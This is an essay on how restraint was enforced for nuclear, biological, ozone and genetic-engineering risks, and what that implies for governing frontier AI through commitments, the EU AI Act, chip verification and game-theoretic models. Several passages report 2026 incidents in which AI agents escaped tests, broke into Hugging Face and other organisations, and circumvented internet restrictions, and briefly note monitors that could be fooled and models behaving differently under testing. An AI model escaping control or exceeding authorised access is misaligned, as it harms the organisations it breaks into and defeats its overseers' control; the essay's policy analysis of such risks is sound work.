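Genetic engineering began with scientists restraining themselves. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that live in the human gut. He gave up the experiment after colleagues objected. Berg had wanted to do it, so his decision is good evidence of persuasion. In 1974 he and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did.

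The pause ended in February 1975 at a meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people, mostly scientists, agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments.

The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made these ideas conditions of its funding. A researcher who ignored them could lose her grants, and her university could lose its own, so colleagues had a reason to watch one another. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost federal grants and his position as a division head. When early fears proved exaggerated, the NIH relaxed its rules, which it could do much faster than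 governments can amend a treaty.

The recombinant DNA rules that came out of the Asilomar conference worked best for researchers who needed public money. Companies didn't have to follow them, though most said they would. The conference organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was using the same techniques to develop weapons.

Asilomar also did not deal with editing human embryos, which changes the genes that a child will pass on. By 2015 a tool called CRISPR had made this fairly easy, and the organisers of an international summit declared that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until the technique was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A third child from his edited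 embryos was born in 2019.

He knew about the norm, and seems to have expected fame for being first. He had told several foreign scientists about his plans. Some advised him against them, but none warned the public, so the norm failed both with him and with colleagues who might have stopped him. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited what he did but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, with a sentence of up to seven years.

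Scientists almost unanimously condemned the experiment, and no other births of gene-edited babies are publicly known. The norm or the prison sentence may have deterred others, or another scientist could have done it without announcing it. There is still no global treaty. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, five of them with exceptions. In the United States, a clause that Congress has attached to annual budgets since 2015 stops regulators from considering applications. American start-ups nonetheless announced research towards edited babies in 2025.

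### What made the difference

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Ozone | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Most countries will never acquire them | Nobody will make or keep them | Countries will stop making CFCs | Scientists will take precautions and not create edited children |
| Who could break it | Governments with advanced industry | Governments, and increasingly small groups | Chemical companies | Individual scientists and clinics |
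| How a breach shows | Inspections, spies, traces of material | Defectors or accidents | Measurements of the air | Colleagues or the scientist's own announcement |
| What followed | Sanctions, bombing, or a new nuclear power | Denial, then limited access for outsiders | Exposure, help and local policing | Lost grants, and later prison |
| What norms added | Probably restrained use, less clearly acquisition | Made cheats hide | Made exposure embarrassing | Most of the early restraint |
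| Late 2026 | In force but under strain | In force without inspectors | In force and largely working | National rules and no global treaty |

The ozone agreement had advantages beyond its trade penalties and fund, so its record does not show that those tools can control every technology. Companies soon had affordable substitutes for CFCs, and some electronics firms found they could clean circuit boards with water instead. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements. The United States had reason to act even if other countries did not. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that acting alone would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer.

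The other technologies had substitutes too, but a substitute only works if whoever decides whether to break the rule finds it acceptable. South Korea could give up nuclear weapons more easily because American troops protected it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons when the United States had thousands of nuclear ones. The parents in He Jiankui's experiment already had a safe way to avoid passing on HIV, but he had no other way to become the first person to edit a baby.

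There are only four cases, and they differ in too many ways to work out how much each feature contributed. The CFC-11 episode allows a better comparison because the treaty, the chemical and the substitutes stayed the same. Factories cheated while governments relied on reported production, and emissions fell after scientists traced them. Detection therefore seems to have mattered in its own right, though it worked only because China chose to act.

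Enforcement was most feasible when a breach left traces the violator couldn't remove, the technology needed rare materials or large factories, and someone powerful could withhold something the violator wanted. Nuclear weapons meet all three conditions for a country like Taiwan, but North Korea had little left that others could withhold. Biological weapons meet hardly any of these conditions.

At first, restraint came mostly from persuasion. Berg and his colleagues paused their experiments before any government had rules to enforce, and the movement against nuclear weapons made their use harder for Eisenhower to contemplate at a time when no treaty forbade it. In December 2024, 38 scientists likewise warned against creating "mirror" bacteria, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in normal life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Several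 of the scientists had hoped to make mirror cells themselves but gave up the idea. They lost little by stopping, because the work was probably at least a decade from success and they had other projects.

A ban on engineered pathogens would start with the same advantage, because most biologists already support it. But it would have to last in conditions much closer to those of the Biological Weapons Convention, where the work can be done in small laboratories with ordinary equipment and distant monitoring stations can't detect anything in the air until after a release.

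## What the comparison implies for governing AI

Advanced AI development is much easier for outsiders to observe than work in a small biology laboratory. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford. But a finished model is a file, so anyone who steals a copy can use it without repeating the training. The best time to enforce a rule is therefore before training is finished, while the work is still expensive and easy to find.

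AI companies already have trouble controlling the systems they build. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

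### What the companies promised

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including promises to test their models for dangers and to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's public documents for evidence of a yes. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the search ended, scored 13 percent. The average for protecting weights was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

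These scores measure what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues note that a company may have kept a promise without publishing the proof, especially on security, and that some signatories hardly develop models at all. A high score is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI might have tested its models even if it had made no commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which is close to what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom meant by a treaty's depth.

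At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies each agreed to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would do this, but eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

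*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low scores. Many commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what the company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had complied. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how a company could turn such commitments into specific controls for an outside reviewer to check. For instance, the company might replace "protect the weights" with a rule that two named people must approve every copy.

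A clear promise is easier to check, but a company under pressure may withdraw it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy of not pausing unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A conditional cooperator behaves this way when it expects others to carry on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a similar warning in June 2025, arguing that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety practices as models grew more powerful, and that legislation might be needed to keep them doing so (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

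In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of its board oversee the results. But the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

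The American nuclear industry's own inspectorate also began as an agreement among companies, but it had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a reactor. The AI accord has no such backing yet, though according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the accord would become an example of soft law leading to binding law.

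### Why companies paused anyway

Companies paused some AI development in 2026, although nobody could have enforced a promise to do so. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that after the attack on Hugging Face it had suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused more of its work after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. According to Reuters, it also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

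On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), though it had released two earlier that month.

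OpenAI paused after failures it could hardly ignore. Amodei said no incident had caused Anthropic's delay. He said the company wanted better security and better alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). If so, Anthropic gave up something it wanted, which is better evidence of persuasion than a promise.

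But Anthropic also had more to fear by then than it had in the spring. On 26 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, demanded testimony from its executives (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026)). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, helped by voters' worries about AI, which made legislation more likely. Anthropic also became a public company that month, and its new shareholders might have valued either speed or caution. In terms of the compliance condition, its concern for safety (v), its reputation (s) and the expected penalty (pF) could all have contributed to the delay. It would have been easier to attribute the delay to concern for safety if it had come before the summer's incidents and investigations.

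The delay is also limited. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). A company that slows down alone reduces the danger from its own models, but other companies can still advance the frontier at nearly the same speed.

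Staff can pressure a company from inside. Employees of AI companies joined calls for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Companies compete for a small number of skilled researchers, so they have reason to care what those researchers think. Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this process a "race to the top".

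It is a good example of social cohesion working across rival organisations. However, thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that this encourages others to race too. He also considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, other companies could copy them all and still be unsafe.

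Amodei doesn't rely on example alone. In September he asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments and industry to control the pace of development together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety. In November he asked for legislation, because a single company that ignored voluntary standards could endanger the public. Diario TI lists his five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
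2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block dangerous ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work.
5. An agency could stop companies from training or using models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

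The fourth principle addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Rules with penalties behind them

The European Union already has a binding law, the AI Act, which covers companies that provide general-purpose models (those that can do many kinds of task) on the European market. All of these companies must document their models and summarise their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also address dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

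Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). It can also restrict access to a model (Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026)).

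Even the maximum fine may be too small to deter violations. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If delaying a model for safety reasons would cost it 5 percent of its turnover, or €2.5 billion, it would be better off paying the fine. Losing access to the market is a stronger threat. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine.

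The AI Office has so far stayed near the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, asking developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the models itself (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

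By late November the Commission was still gathering information. A group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged it to use all its powers, including fines and removal from the market (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). But it also faces pressure not to. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price" (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Companies that expect such threats to work have less reason to fear a fine.

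The law may also leave a gap, because the summer's incidents happened during testing and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Amodei's first principle would make clear that the rules begin before a model goes on sale. The EU has at least made it easier for insiders to report what they see, through an anonymous inbox. Such reports could matter a great deal, because a defector revealed more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than the treaty against such weapons did.

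Several US states, including Illinois and New York, have passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Nobody has paid a penalty yet, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is about half an hour's revenue. Companies could treat a fine that small as a price, as late parents did in Haifa, unless the bad publicity hurts them more.

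The FTC is using older powers. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI information demands, each more than 50 pages long, but by early November it had taken no formal action against either company. A federal task force has also ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, after Anthropic and OpenAI delayed some reports, according to Infobae.

It is hard to know how much a penalty can achieve when a company breaks a rule by accident. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, cites logs as evidence that the AI systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, companies can avoid a penalty by giving better instructions. If they can't reliably predict what their agents will do, a fine gives them a reason to improve their controls but not the knowledge to do it. The managerial school of treaty scholars would want regulators to help companies with those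 controls before punishing anyone, though a company that keeps running agents it can't control is also making a choice.

### What outsiders could verify

A country's laws can't control what other countries do. The EU is seeking a global AI agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The campaigners who wrote to European leaders want those leaders to support an international Technology Stability Board proposed by Canada. In 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a stricter agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs. Since the two countries don't trust each other, any such treaty would need verification.

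Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says. American lawmakers are already considering closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Like plutonium, these chips are scarce and hard to make, but they don't leave radioactive traces when moved.

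Large data centres are also difficult to hide. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ calculations, and a chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second. A run of that size would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips working for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need about 40 megawatts, as much as a town. Satellites could see the building and its cooling equipment, and inspectors could check its electricity supply. A government could split the work among 30 sites of about 1.4 megawatts each, which would be much harder to notice, but training would be slower and more complicated.

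Inspectors would then need to find out what the chips were doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched it. If a company secretly used 10 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 50 chips would include at least one from that run 99.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If it used only 1 percent, the chance would be 39 percent. The method depends on chips that their owners can't tamper with, and on inspectors knowing about all the chips.

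Verifying limits on training runs will also become less useful as developers find more efficient methods. If the number of calculations needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 29,000 chips to train would take about 900 after five years. The limit would have to keep falling, and would eventually apply to universities and ordinary businesses. Inspectors also can't see a new method in a researcher's head or be sure that a company has deleted every copy of a model.

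Amodei would rather regulate what models can do than how much computing power they use. A model's abilities are closer to what people worry about, but they are harder to check. An inspector can count chips without understanding AI, but testing a model's abilities takes skill, and the model may behave differently in tests than in use. A foreign inspector would also find it hard to verify the proposed waiting period. She would have to know that nobody had used the new model to improve the next one, and the records that could show this would belong to the company.

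A treaty could therefore limit very large training runs fairly reliably for some years. It would be a poor way to restrain small projects, and it could give little assurance about what a government does with a model it already has.

### A penalty only for broken promises

Even a regulator that could see everything would have to decide what to punish. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) suggests letting companies choose whether to promise to work safely, and punishing only those that break the promise.

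In the model, two companies race to develop an AI product. A careful company takes safety precautions at every step, which cost money and slow it down. A careless one works s times as fast but has a chance r of causing a disaster that destroys its winnings. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and if both finish together they share it. Companies tend to copy whichever approach earns more.

In the main example, a careless company is 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is worth 100 units for each round of a careful race. Two careful companies therefore earn about 50 each per round. If nothing went wrong, two careless companies would earn 75 each, and a careless company racing a careful one would earn 150. The table shows these earnings multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, and leaves out the much smaller costs and profits during the race.

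| Risk of disaster (r) | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 60 each | 120 |
| 50% | 50 each | 37.5 each | 75 |
| 80% | 50 each | 15 each | 30 |

When the risk is 20 percent, both companies do better by being careless. When it is 50 percent, both would be better off being careful, but each can gain by being careless. When it is 80 percent, a careless company earns less than a careful one on average if it is equally likely to meet either kind, so carefulness spreads without any penalty. Han and colleagues show that the companies face a dilemma when

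1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s)

which here means a risk between 33 and 78 percent.

A regulator could punish all careless work by slowing down whoever does it. This helps in the dilemma but does harm when the risk is low, because it stops careless work that would benefit both companies. If the regulator knew the risk, it could punish carelessness only when necessary. But it may not be able to estimate the risk of a new technology until companies are using it widely.

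Han and colleagues therefore add a step before the race, when each company can offer to work carefully. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a company commits and then works carelessly, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed. A company that refuses to commit can be careless without penalty.

A committed company stays careful only if its rival also commits. If the rival refuses, both race. When the risk is 50 percent, a company that refuses earns 37.5, while two companies that commit earn 50 each, so commitment spreads. When the risk is 20 percent, refusing earns 60 and committing earns 50, so companies refuse and the useful work continues. In the model, voluntary commitments do better than punishing all careless work when the risk is low and punishment is cheap and effective, because a general penalty would then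 suppress useful work. They also do better in much of the dilemma when punishment is less effective. But if the penalty for breaking a commitment is too weak, some companies commit and then cheat.

The Seoul commitments and the White House accord include no penalty for companies that break their promises. The FTC might be able to penalize them, since a company that advertises a safety practice and doesn't follow it could be deceiving its customers. But the risk of a penalty would also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises or to withdraw a demanding one, as Anthropic did in February.

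The model is much less suitable for catastrophic risks, because a disaster in it harms only the company that was careless. In the main example, a careful race lasts 100 rounds and the prize is worth 10,000 units. When the risk of disaster is 20 percent per race, two careless companies run 1.5 races in those 100 rounds and earn about 12,000 units together instead of 10,000. The expected number of disasters is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3, so the harm to outsiders would outweigh the extra 2,000 if each disaster did more than about 6,700 units of it, or two-thirds of the prize, and an engineered pandemic would do vastly more. A rule that lets companies opt out also has the weakness of Hauser's partly binding vote, which failed to protect the pool from the people it didn't bind. The weakness is worse here because one company's refusal makes the other careless too.

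Voluntary commitments with a penalty for breaking them suit risks that fall mainly on a company and its customers, who can choose another product. The case for rules that bind every company is stronger when one careless company could harm everyone.

### Cheaper persuasion and cheaper surveillance

AI also changes how well persuasion and enforcement work in general. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

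If this holds up, one of the main practical limits on persuasion, the time needed to talk with people individually, will weaken. Talking for half an hour with each of a million people takes 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of work for one person. AI could hold all those conversations in a day. It could also answer each person's particular objections, which a publicity campaign can't do.

But anyone can use persuasive AI, including people who want a dangerous experiment to go ahead. AI companies own the most capable models and have an interest in how governments regulate them. A donation also takes only one decision, whereas people must stay committed to a long-run goal for decades. Even if AI persuaded 99 percent of the million people able to build a weapon not to build one, 10,000 would remain. People might also think a rule less legitimate if they learned that its supporters had used AI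 to change their minds. Tyler's work suggests that people want to be heard, and a conversation designed to produce a particular answer may not count as being heard.

AI also makes surveillance cheaper, as Bostrom assumed when he imagined universal monitoring. A more immediate use of AI is to monitor other AI systems. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, an independent research group that investigated the attack. A person spending a minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. An AI monitor could read them as the agents wrote them and alert people before the attack.

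Such a monitor might also make inspections more acceptable. The United States rejected inspections of its biological laboratories partly for fear of exposing secrets. Two governments could agree on a program that examines each laboratory's records and reports only whether the laboratory has broken the rules. But both would have to trust the program, and neither could be certain the other hadn't found a way to fool it. A monitor trained similarly to the systems it watches may also overlook the same things they do.

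When a single breach would be catastrophic, enforcement gains more from cheap surveillance than persuasion gains from becoming cheaper, because surveillance could cover the few people who remain unconvinced. But cheap surveillance also makes enforcement easier to abuse and could help make a bad regime permanent.

### The case against binding rules

People who oppose binding rules for AI often accept that AI is dangerous. They think that lawmakers will get the rules wrong, that someone will misuse the power to enforce them, or that rivals who aren't bound by them will win.

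Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that AI risks were still poorly understood and that premature regulation could be ill-conceived. He recommended that companies quickly adopt rough commitments and revise them as they found problems. He acknowledged that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high levels of risk. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (October 2025) proposed requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks and how they intend their models to behave. Under this proposal, courts would deal with actual harm, and states would not pass certain kinds of new AI laws for three years.

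Both approaches rely on people learning from mistakes, so they work better for break-ins by AI agents than for catastrophes. The incidents of 2026 weaken the argument that it is too early to know what to regulate, at least for basic duties such as reporting break-ins. They are much less useful for deciding where to set a capability threshold, and Amodei proposes no figures.

Legislatures are also slow. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this is a reason to act sooner, but a slow legislature would also be slow to correct a bad rule. One remedy is to put the duty to be safe into law and let an expert agency change the details, as the US National Institutes of Health did for genetic engineering, though this gives the agency a good deal of power.

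Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to this feature of Amodei's plan. He says Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that large companies with many lawyers would write the rules to keep competitors out (Freedom Bunker). Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the second complaint, but a company approaching the frontier would still face rules its larger rivals had helped write.

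Officials with the power to stop a model could use it against a company that had criticised the government. To guard against this, courts could review such orders, and the power could expire unless the legislature renewed it, as the legal authority for Britain's army does. Leaving AI unregulated would also concentrate power, because a few companies would decide for everyone how much risk to take, and voters can't remove their executives.

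Rivals are the hardest problem. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If his waiting period halved a company's research speed for 90 days after each new model, a company that trained two models a year would lose 90 days of progress a year. A six-month lead would disappear in two years if its Chinese competitors didn't slow down. This is partly why he rejects a complete pause. "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first," he writes, as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

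Others reply that winning the race wouldn't help if nobody could control the resulting AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. An American ban would not bind China, so it would need a treaty to work. A lead also helps little if someone can steal the leader's model, so security is useful whichever side is right.

Governments could try to bring rivals under the rules as the Montreal Protocol did, by penalizing countries that stay outside. An obvious way to do this is to allow sales of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. But Amodei wants the United States to keep restricting chip exports to China even while coordinating with it on safety. China might still agree because it fears uncontrolled AI too, but it would get no chips in return.
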